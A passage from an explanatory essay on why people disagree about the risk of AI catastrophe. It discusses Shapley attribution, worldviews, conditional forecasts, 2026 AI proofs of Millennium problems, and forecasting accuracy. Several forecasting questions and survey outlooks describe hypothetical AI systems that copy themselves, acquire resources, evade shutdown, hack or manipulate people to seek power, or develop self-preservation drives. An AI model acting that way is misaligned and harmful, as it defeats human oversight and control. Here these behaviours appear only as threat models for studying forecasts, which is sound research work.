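If Marc adopts Lena's view of the race first, his total rises by 6.8 points, and adopting her escape table then adds 9.0, so the escape table seems to matter more. If he adopts the escape table first, it adds only 5.6 points and her view of the race then adds 10.2, so the race seems to matter more. The order affects how much each change adds because a race adds more to the risk estimate of someone who thinks it would probably lead to an escape.

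Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every possible order. The race gets (6.8 + 10.2) / 2 = 8.5 points and the escape table gets (5.6 + 9.0) / 2 = 7.3, which add up to the whole gap of 15.8 points. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses this method to divide a change in an outcome over time among the tables that changed, and the same calculation works for the difference between two people's beliefs.

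The number of combinations doubles with every table in dispute, so ten tables would require 1,024 totals. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) compares Shapley averaging with changing the tables in a single order, which requires much less computation but ignores how the effect of one change depends on the others. For a small network with known probabilities, a computer can calculate every combination almost instantly. The number of combinations matters more when analysts have to estimate each one from data.

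In models that only multiply, such as SaferAI's, the order makes no difference if you work with logarithms. Murray and colleagues did this when they used Shapley values to divide the increase in risk from AI among the parts of each model. The same is true of Nora and Omar's chain, but the order still matters in Lena and Marc's network, because risks from different routes don't simply multiply.

A Shapley value divides a gap fairly, but it doesn't predict how much a conversation would change someone's forecast. If Lena persuaded Marc about the race and nothing else, his total would rise by 6.8 points, not by the Shapley value of 8.5. Researchers should therefore publish the total for each combination as well as the average.

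### Comparing people who would draw different diagrams

Many people on opposite sides of the debate would not accept the same causal diagram. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds that optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI differ mainly in their causal mechanisms and their forecasts about emergence and control. Optimists treat AI as a product whose makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists think people will not be able to foresee its abilities and failures.

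A researcher can compare two people's causal networks on any event that appears in both. Each network gives the probability of the event, and the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The researcher can use these to calculate the value of information and the value of discrimination, even if the two people disagree about everything that happens between the event and the catastrophe.

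Molly recommends asking each person to make forecasts using the other's diagram. This may reveal a crux that one of them had never considered and wants to add, or show that they organise the subject differently. In Molly's example, Arjun thinks about how competent institutions are in general, while Bernice considers a government's performance in each crisis separately. Two questions that seem almost redundant to Arjun may therefore both be essential to Bernice.

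Asking about each crisis alone could miss this difference. Suppose Arjun and Bernice both think a government would have a 50% chance of mishandling a cyberattack and the same chance of mishandling a pandemic. If the government mishandled the cyberattack, Arjun would raise his estimate for the pandemic to 90%, while Bernice would stay at 50%. Arjun therefore thinks there is a 45% chance that it mishandles both, while Bernice thinks there is a 25% chance. To find such disagreements, a researcher has to ask how the events are related as well as how likely each one is.

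The researcher can also combine the diagrams, keeping every event and arrow from both. Someone who thinks an arrow has no effect can give the same probabilities whether or not the cause is present. The disagreement about structure then becomes a disagreement about probabilities, and the researcher can swap tables as before. Combining the diagrams makes the tables larger, and the arrows may form a loop if the two people disagree about which event causes which.

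People with different models can also compare which interventions they prefer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which interventions work best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the size of the risk. Lena and Marc start at 22.2% and 6.4%, but both would rather prevent a race than an escape. Preventing a race would reduce their estimates to 6.9% and 3.0%, while preventing an escape would reduce them only to 10.4% and 4.8%. Two people who draw different diagrams can compare their rankings too, as long as both diagrams include the interventions.

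## Disagreements that conditional forecasts do not capture

Two people can agree on every arrow in a causal network and still assign very different conditional probabilities because they trust different kinds of evidence. In the 2023 study, near-term cruxes explained only a small share of the gap between the typical skeptic and the typical concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments about AI depended on broader beliefs about how the world changes and which evidence is reliable.

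### Two starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought a forecast of extinction within decades needed very strong support, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that people will survive alongside machines much smarter than themselves, since many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents.

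The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theory. Blake, a skeptic, told Wesley that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake also compared predictions of AI catastrophe to fears about the Y2K computer bug. Wesley, from the concerned group, thought past cases were a poorer guide to AI than to most forecasting questions. Wesley considered the basic argument simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what goals it would have.

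Rosenberg and colleagues drew these contrasts from comments, calls and a final survey, and they say a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. If worldviews explain the dispute, the two groups should also disagree about subjects other than AI, such as how quickly a new energy source will spread. Researchers could ask such questions and score the answers. Starting points can also change, as they did for the concerned participant who reexamined the record of early humans.

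### Why one event leaves the gap open

The calculation can include a worldview as the probability that a theory is true. Let T be the theory that the concerned group is broadly right about AI, meaning that very capable systems tend to develop dangerous goals and people can't reliably stop them. In this invented example, a skeptic and a concerned person agree that a catastrophe has a 40% chance if T is true and a 0.02% chance if it is false. The concerned person gives T a 50% chance and the skeptic gives it 0.25%, so their overall probabilities of catastrophe match their groups' medians of 20% and 0.12%.

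Evaluators then report that an AI system has a dangerous ability. Both people think such a finding is five times as likely if T is true as if T is false, so each multiplies their odds on T by five. The concerned person's odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and the skeptic's from 1:399 to 5:399. The table shows their estimates of the probability of catastrophe after several findings of equal strength, assuming the findings are independent once we know whether T is true.

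| Findings | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20.0% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 0.51% | 33.3% | 32.8 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 38.5% | 36.1 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 39.7% | 30.1 |
| 4 | 24.4% | 39.9% | 15.5 |
| 5 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5 |

These two people interpret every finding the same way, but after any single finding, P(U|C) is still 0.51% for one and 33% for the other. The gap falls below its original size only after the fourth finding. If evaluators looked and found nothing, the gap would narrow because the concerned person would be reassured. A researcher who asked about one event at a time could conclude that evidence hardly matters to the skeptic, although five findings would nearly end the disagreement.

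Agreement is even harder when people trust the evidence to different degrees. If the skeptic suspects that evaluators can get harmless systems to behave alarmingly, they might consider each finding only twice as likely if T is true as if it is false. After five findings, the skeptic's estimate would be 3% instead of 35.5%.

Trust can also explain why people disagree so much after reading the same essays. The weight someone gives to a convincing argument should depend on how often they think equally convincing arguments are wrong. Suppose two readers both give T a 10% chance, and both think there is a 90% chance that someone would have produced a convincing argument for T if it were true. One thinks there would be a 10% chance of such an argument even if T were false, and the other puts that chance at 80%. After reading the argument, the first gives T a 50% chance and the second gives it 11%.

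Some participants gave very different conditional forecasts even when the skeptic expected the event. One question asked whether an AI system would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030. Flint, a skeptic, gave this a 75% chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 33%. If it happened, Yael's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 17.5% to 21%, while Flint's would stay at 1.1%. Flint expected more from robots than Yael did, but didn't think their abilities affected the danger.

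The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) can't disagree if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of shared priors problematic. The participants in 2023 probably never shared priors about AI, and many doubted the other side's reasoning, so Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree after eight weeks of discussion.

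### Whether skeptics have met the arguments

A simpler explanation, which Field (2025) suggests in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is that some AI experts may be skeptical of AI risk because they don't know the case for it. Field asked 111 experts, mostly academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers pointed to two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

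The first outlook was more common among people who knew less about AI safety. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

Worried people may be more likely to study the arguments, so these results don't show that learning the arguments makes people worried. The sample also included some AI safety researchers, who knew the terms and were mostly worried already. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also randomly assigned people to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology,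 and found no clear effect on their views.

The skeptics in the 2023 study are stronger evidence against this explanation. Unfamiliarity may account for the doubts of many AI researchers, but it can't explain why these skeptics' median estimate was still far below 1% at the end of the study, when they could describe the concerned group's main arguments.

Only about 10% of the people invited to take Field's survey did so, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Agreement with a general statement can also mean little. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

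### Facts, causes and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to look for the source of the disagreement in guests' statements about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. In the September 2026 version, two models separately break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combines the results. The models label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and add premises the speaker seems to have left unstated. They then compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to look for premises that contradict each other.

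They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and judged that the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them. The table covers the conflicting pairs. A root disagreement is one that doesn't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
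| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | About 5.5% | About 4% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential failure.

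The method can compare people who have never met, but nobody can ask the speakers what they meant. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models had to supply, and speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. However, the podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and a count of contradictions doesn't show how much each one affects anyone's probability of catastrophe. The three researchers also make no claim about why people hold their premises. The table would look the same whether LeCun's forecast of gradual progress came from technical knowledge or from a general belief that the world changes slowly.

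### Agreement about the next few years

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The team behind the essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to spread gradually. In 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes what they agreed on. Both teams thought that AI systems would probably master most existing benchmarks within a few years, that nobody had solved alignment, and that "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029. By strong AGI they meant systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

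They also agreed that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, the world will not be normal. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed in that case. The three *AI 2027* team members gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect it any time soon. On this point the teams resemble Ana and Ben, the invented pair who disagreed only about whether an event would happen. But the world could stop being normal without a catastrophe, so this agreement doesn't show whether they would agree about the risk of one.

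The teams disagree about what their cruxes are. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. In a 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is not a crux for them, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They add that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Yet they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That makes self-improvement a crux for them too, and a researcher could ask how much it would change their estimates.

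Narayanan and Kapoor might refuse to answer a questionnaire about catastrophe by 2100, however, because it relies on a kind of forecasting they reject. They describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another, and they think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful only within the other side's worldview.

The 2023 study, Field's survey, the podcast analysis and the joint statement all suggest that people disagree less about what AI can do today than about whether humans could control much more capable systems. The skeptics in the 2023 study expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, which is close to the first of Field's two outlooks and to the optimists' view in *Why They Disagree*. The four results are not fully independent, since Field took the survey's statements from earlier interviews about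 AI risk and the podcast researchers knew about the 2023 study.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability may also misrepresent what people think. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than randomness, and that probability handles ignorance badly.

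Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three are unknown. Someone who wants to know the chance of rolling a star could get three different answers:

- Belief measures the evidence for a star. Only one side is known to have one, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two sides are known to be blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
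- A probability estimate might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which gives 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If all six sides were visible, the three numbers would be the same.

Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that an AI catastrophe will happen and how certain they are that it won't, and treating the remainder as ignorance. Lohn then calculates a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. A skeptic with 0.05% certainty of catastrophe and 49.95% certainty of safety has a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person with the same certainty of catastrophe but only 0.15% certainty of safety has a probability of 25%. These probabilities are the two groups' initial medians in 2023. They differ 250-fold, but in this example the two people disagree only about how strong the case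 for safety is.

Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the real groups probably had different Beliefs. The result also depends heavily on the conversion rule. If each person instead divided their ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety, the same answers would give probabilities of 25% and 50%. Even under Lohn's rule, raising the concerned person's certainty of catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.1% would raise their probability from 25% to 40%.

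Combined expert estimates are just as sensitive to how the remainder is assigned. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. If they assign the remainder to ignorance, the same rule gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the different methods can produce strange and varied results.

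### Imprecise probabilities and the case for one number

Someone can also express ignorance with an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities. If their range for an ordinary event is 1% to 20%, they would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and would sell the ticket for $20 or more. Between those prices, they would neither buy nor sell.

Someone whose forecast is a range updates it by applying new evidence to every probability in the range. Suppose they can't choose between the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, and then learn something ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their range becomes 1.2% to 71%. Evidence moves both ends of a wide range without necessarily bringing them together, as it does with the forecasts of two people who disagree.

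The main argument for single numbers is that people can compare them and, when the event is near enough, score them. Ranges can be too wide to score; a range of 0% to 100%, for example, can never be wrong. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger argues that policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts, and that explicit ones let people see where each side starts. Lohn agrees that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify the unknowable and that analysts have more practice with probabilities. The brief recommends asking for Belief, Plausibility and a probability, mainly because that would communicate the uncertainty better.

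Conditional forecasts can also reveal ignorance that a single estimate hides. Someone looking at Lohn's die might put the chance of a star at 1/3 before seeing a fourth side. If they keep assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, their estimate will rise to 1/2 if the new side has a star and fall to 1/4 if it is blank. Someone who can see all six sides of another die, two of them with stars, will also say 1/3, but the value of information is zero for them because they have nothing left to learn about the die. Conditional forecasts reveal this difference only if the researcher asks about evidence that would reduce the ignorance. A forecaster who expects to learn nothing useful about AI catastrophe before 2030 will look as certain of their estimate as someone who can see the whole die.

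### Whether ranges would shrink the gap

Ranges would make many disagreements look smaller. Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the six steps to catastrophe gave a range of totals wide enough to include both Lifland's 30% and the 2% from the software engineer who reviewed the report. Someone who compared only the totals could miss how differently the three would respond to the same evidence. If they all learned that the first three premises were true (developers could build such systems, had strong incentives to, and would find them hard to align), Carlsmith's central estimate would rise to about 25%, Lifland's to about 68% and the engineer's to only about 6%.

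A range of plausible estimates can shrink the gap if it leads someone to change their own estimate. If asked, a skeptic at 0.12% who calls anything up to 20% plausible might give the 20% figure a 5% chance of being right. They should then raise their estimate to at least 1%, and the concerned group's median would be at most 20 times theirs instead of 167 times. If the skeptic can't put a number on that chance, the range shows that they are unsure, but the disagreement is as large as before.

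## Checking whether people change their minds as they said they would

A skeptic might say they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found a dangerous ability. This is a prediction about their own future belief, and researchers can check it long before anyone knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. If evaluators find the ability, researchers ask the skeptic again and compare the new estimate with the predicted one. The first opportunity for such a check came in September 2026, when AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which both groups in the 2023 study had considered unlikely.

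### What an event can test

If C happens, a researcher can compare a person's earlier P(U|C) with their new estimate of U. Nobody can check that person's P(U|not C), because C happened. Suppose someone said U had a 20% chance if C happened and a 10% chance if it didn't, and they say 20% after C happens. Their new estimate matches what they said, but they might have reached 20% without C too, in which case C made no difference to their estimate.

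If C doesn't happen, only P(U|not C) can be tested. This will usually be the case in 2030, since most of the 2023 cruxes were events that both groups thought unlikely. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated P(U|not C) from participants' other answers, so the check will mostly test participants against numbers they didn't give themselves.

Even the conditional forecast that can be tested is an average over many possible futures. Imagine a forecaster who gives 20% for P(U|C). They think that if C happens, governments have a two-thirds chance of responding well, which would put their estimate at 10%, and a one-third chance of responding badly, which would put it at 40%. If C happens and governments respond badly, the forecaster will report 40%, which is twice the conditional forecast but exactly what their original beliefs implied. A single mismatch is therefore little evidence that someone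 failed to update as they said they would. Over many cruxes, a coherent person's new estimates should average out to their conditional forecasts. Asking more people about the same crux helps less, because the same other news affects all their estimates.

Asking people the day before C and the day after, to exclude other news, can miss much of their response to C, because important events seldom arrive without warning. Suppose a forecaster gives C a 10% chance and would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 10% if it didn't, so their estimate today is 12%. If early reports then raise the forecaster's probability of C to 80%, their estimate of the risk should rise to 26%, and confirmation of C should add only four points. Someone who compared only the estimates from just before and just after confirmation would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had failed to make most of the 18-point rise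 they predicted.

Comparing people who predicted opposite changes is more informative. Ume and Xander are both in the concerned group. If evaluators find that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown, Ume expects to lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, while Xander expects to raise theirs by ten percentage points. Other news reaches both of them, so if Ume's forecast then fell and Xander's rose, their predictions would explain the changes much better than a general change of mood about AI would.

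Repeated checks could also test Yudkowsky's claim that people change their minds much less when they suppose a surprising event than when they see it. If he is right, people's real changes will usually be larger than they predicted, and the 2023 study's value-of-information scores are too low.

### How to run the check

The researcher first needs a dated record of each person's P(U), P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C), along with their reasons and how they interpreted the event. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the 2023 participants' conditional forecasts under aliases. Anyone can use these to work out how each participant should have reacted to an event, but only someone who knows who the participants are can ask whether they reacted that way.

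The researcher should also decide in advance who will judge whether C has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues assigned different judges to different questions. If it is unclear whether the United States has adopted enough of a list of AI policies, a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each camp will decide. Experts chosen only by the concerned group will decide whether anyone has found a theoretical solution to alignment. A skeptic who distrusts those experts could reasonably keep the same forecast after they announce a solution. It is therefore worth recording both the official answer and whether each participant thinks C has happened.

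At least six of the 2023 questions can be answered only if somebody runs a contest or survey around 2030. For one of them, someone would have to ask 100 evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex systems researchers whether most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation.

At follow-up, the researcher should ask people for a new estimate of U before showing them their old answers, since they may repeat an old prediction to look consistent. The researcher should then ask whether they think C has happened and how much it changed their estimate, before showing them the original forecast and asking them to explain any difference. Dropouts can bias the results, because the people who still reply may be the ones whose views have changed least.

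### AI solves a Millennium Prize problem

One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. An AI system counts as responsible if people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The median probability was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the skeptics.

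OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by an internal AI system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and it passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that, after about 88 hours, the system proved two of the Clay Institute's four versions of the problem, the two in which the equations fail. OpenAI had given the system all six remaining Millennium problems, and Noam Brown, one of the company's researchers, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

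A second solution followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

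A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides the official answer to the 2023 question, but on the published criteria the answer has been "yes" since 8 September, more than three years before the deadline. The fluid equations are the clearer case because AI agents did the searching. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof himself, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge might question whether one suggestion amounts to the "key pieces", but one solved problem is enough for a "yes".

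Credit for the September proof is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute is unlikely to change the answer to the forecasting question, which concerns how people found the key pieces, not who had related ideas first.

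The event surprised both groups if they still held their 2023 views, but neither had expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The median value of information was 0.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics.

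The concerned group's figures even suggest the news would be slightly reassuring, although medians may not describe any individual's view. Williams, however, asks in a subtitle whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". If concerned participants now see it that way, they failed to anticipate their own reaction. Repeating the survey could show whether this happened, as long as participants were also asked what else had changed their minds since 2023.

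The skeptics forecast this question better. If we treat each group's median as one person's forecast, the skeptic gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the concerned person did. This is a small advantage on a single question, but it counts against the idea that skeptics dismiss the risk because they always expect less of AI.

The Riemann proof is also relevant to another 2023 question, whether AI will reliably write programs of over 10,000 lines without bugs before 2030. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 70%. Proof checkers have now accepted a library 1,700 times that long. But one library is weak evidence of reliability, and passing a proof checker isn't the same as doing what a program's users need.

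### The questions about evaluators and shutdown

The table gives the original medians for six of the 2023 questions and what determines each answer. The estimates of catastrophe are those participants predicted they would give if the answer was "yes".

| Question | Chance of "yes": concerned | Chance of "yes": skeptical | Catastrophe if "yes": concerned | Catastrophe if "yes": skeptical | What determines the answer |
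|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Collatz, Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | A panel's ruling; "yes" on the published criteria since September 2026 |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% | A contest in 2030 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | Evaluators' conclusions by the end of 2030 |
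| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | Events by 2030, with no named judge |
| Three of five alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% | The researchers' own statements by 2030 |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | A new survey in 2030 |

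The question about evaluators has detailed criteria. METR, or a project with similar aims, must conclude that leading AI models have all three of these abilities:

- They can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- They can obtain the resources they need to run and to make copies.
- They can successfully resist being shut down outside a controlled environment.

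The evidence must come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely simulate them. The evaluators apply their own standards of effectiveness. If several projects disagree, a panel of experts determines the majority view.

Even an incident in which a system showed all three abilities would therefore not be enough for a "yes" unless an evaluator drew the required conclusion about them. A "yes" wouldn't require any harm, either. The criteria don't specify how hard the evasion must be. An evaluator could reasonably accept either outlasting one careless operator or surviving a determined effort by a large company or a government, which is much harder. People could also disagree about whether a model that plans well but has never carried out its plans qualifies, because the first condition requires only plans. A "no" can't be final until 31 December 2030.

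The shutdown question is easier to satisfy than its summary suggests. It requires that a developer try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system has sought power at least once. Power-seeking includes taking a large amount of computing power, trying to manipulate people into acting for the system, hacking, and trying to get around limits on its activities, as long as the system acts autonomously.

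The criteria require the shutdown to come after the behaviour, but not to be caused by it. Under a literal reading, the answer would be "yes" if a model hacked something on its own initiative and its developer retired it a year later to save money. Participants can't have had such a case in mind when the concerned group's median rose to 30% for a "yes". The criteria also leave unclear whether stopping one run of a model counts as disabling it, and whether hacking is autonomous when the model was told to solve a security exercise. No judge is named, so a literal reader and one who looks for the intended meaning could give opposite answers about the same events. The organisers should choose between these readings now, before either camp has a stake in the result.

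The contest between AI and superforecasters has clearer rules. Both sides must answer the same 100 questions, half of them with a long statistical record, such as the price of oil, and half without one, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. Brier scores, which are based on the squared error of each probability, decide the winner. The contest takes place in 2030 and has its own mix of questions, so even a decisive AI victory in an earlier tournament would not settle its outcome. But such a victory would give participants good reason to change P(C), and with it their estimate of U.

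Rosenberg and colleagues didn't list the starting estimates of the five people in the question about alignment researchers, so the answer depends on what those people say they used to believe. Nothing in Christiano's 2026 warning of a near-term loss of control suggests that he has halved his estimate. The answer could still be "yes" if three of the other four have halved theirs.

### How accurate the 2022 forecasts were

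Researchers can also check whether people forecast the events themselves correctly. The 2022 tournament provides much more evidence on this than the 2023 study, because 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on those questions, which also cover climate technology and nuclear and biological weapons.

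Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved. The figures come from the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
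| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts were clearly less wrong on these four questions. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and together the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four follow largely from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. If we count that surprise once, the ratio is only between two and four.

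The experts' advantage on AI didn't carry over to the other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts' median forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but members of the public did far worse.

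More important for the dispute about catastrophe, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. So neither side yet has a better forecasting record that people could use to settle the argument.

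This is weak evidence that accuracy and views on extinction are unrelated, because the questions were a poor test of the relevant skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions may be little evidence of how well someone would foresee a sharp break with the past, which the concerned group fears.

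The AI results also don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but both groups in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100. They disagreed mainly about what such systems would do and whether people could control them, and the benchmark results don't test those beliefs.

More forecasting questions will resolve in 2030. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the 2030 results to show which side of their own study forecast AI better, but they leave open how much those results should affect trust in forecasts for 2100.

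### Repeat surveys and public forecasts

To check whether people changed their minds as they said they would, researchers have to question the same people again. The published data from the 2023 study contain conditional forecasts made during the project, but no later answers to compare with them. The 2022 tournament has the same limitation. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022 and mentions plans for future rounds. At least one 2023 crux requires such a round, because the organisers must survey the tournament's superforecasters again in 2030 to find out whether their median estimate of extinction has reached 5%.

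Waiting until then would waste the best opportunity so far. The 2023 participants could say now how much the Millennium Prize solutions changed their estimates, while they still remember what they thought before September. By 2030, they will have trouble separating the effect of that news from the effects of later events.

A panel that answers regularly would avoid this problem. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer questions roughly once a month, so the institute could compare forecasts made shortly before and after an event. To test conditional forecasts, it would need to ask the panel for P(U), P(C) and both conditional estimates before the event, then ask the same members for P(U) again afterward. Because these experts aren't the 22 people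 from 2023, the results wouldn't show whether the skeptics and the concerned group had changed their minds as they said they would.

In August 2024, Metaculus opened a series of ten public forecasting questions based on the work of McCaslin and colleagues. It includes their question about AI reducing the human population below 5,000 and four of their most informative indicators. For each indicator, users estimate the risk if the event happens and if it doesn't. The series runs until 2100, so it could record how forecasts change as the indicators resolve. But the average could change because new users joined, even if nobody changed their mind, so a useful check would follow individual accounts.

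The same questions on Manifold show how unreliable public conditional forecasts can be when few people take part. In May 2026, the very thinly traded market Manifold's *will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals* had these prices:

| Indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
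| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI cuts many people off from essential services before 2030 | 34% | 8% |

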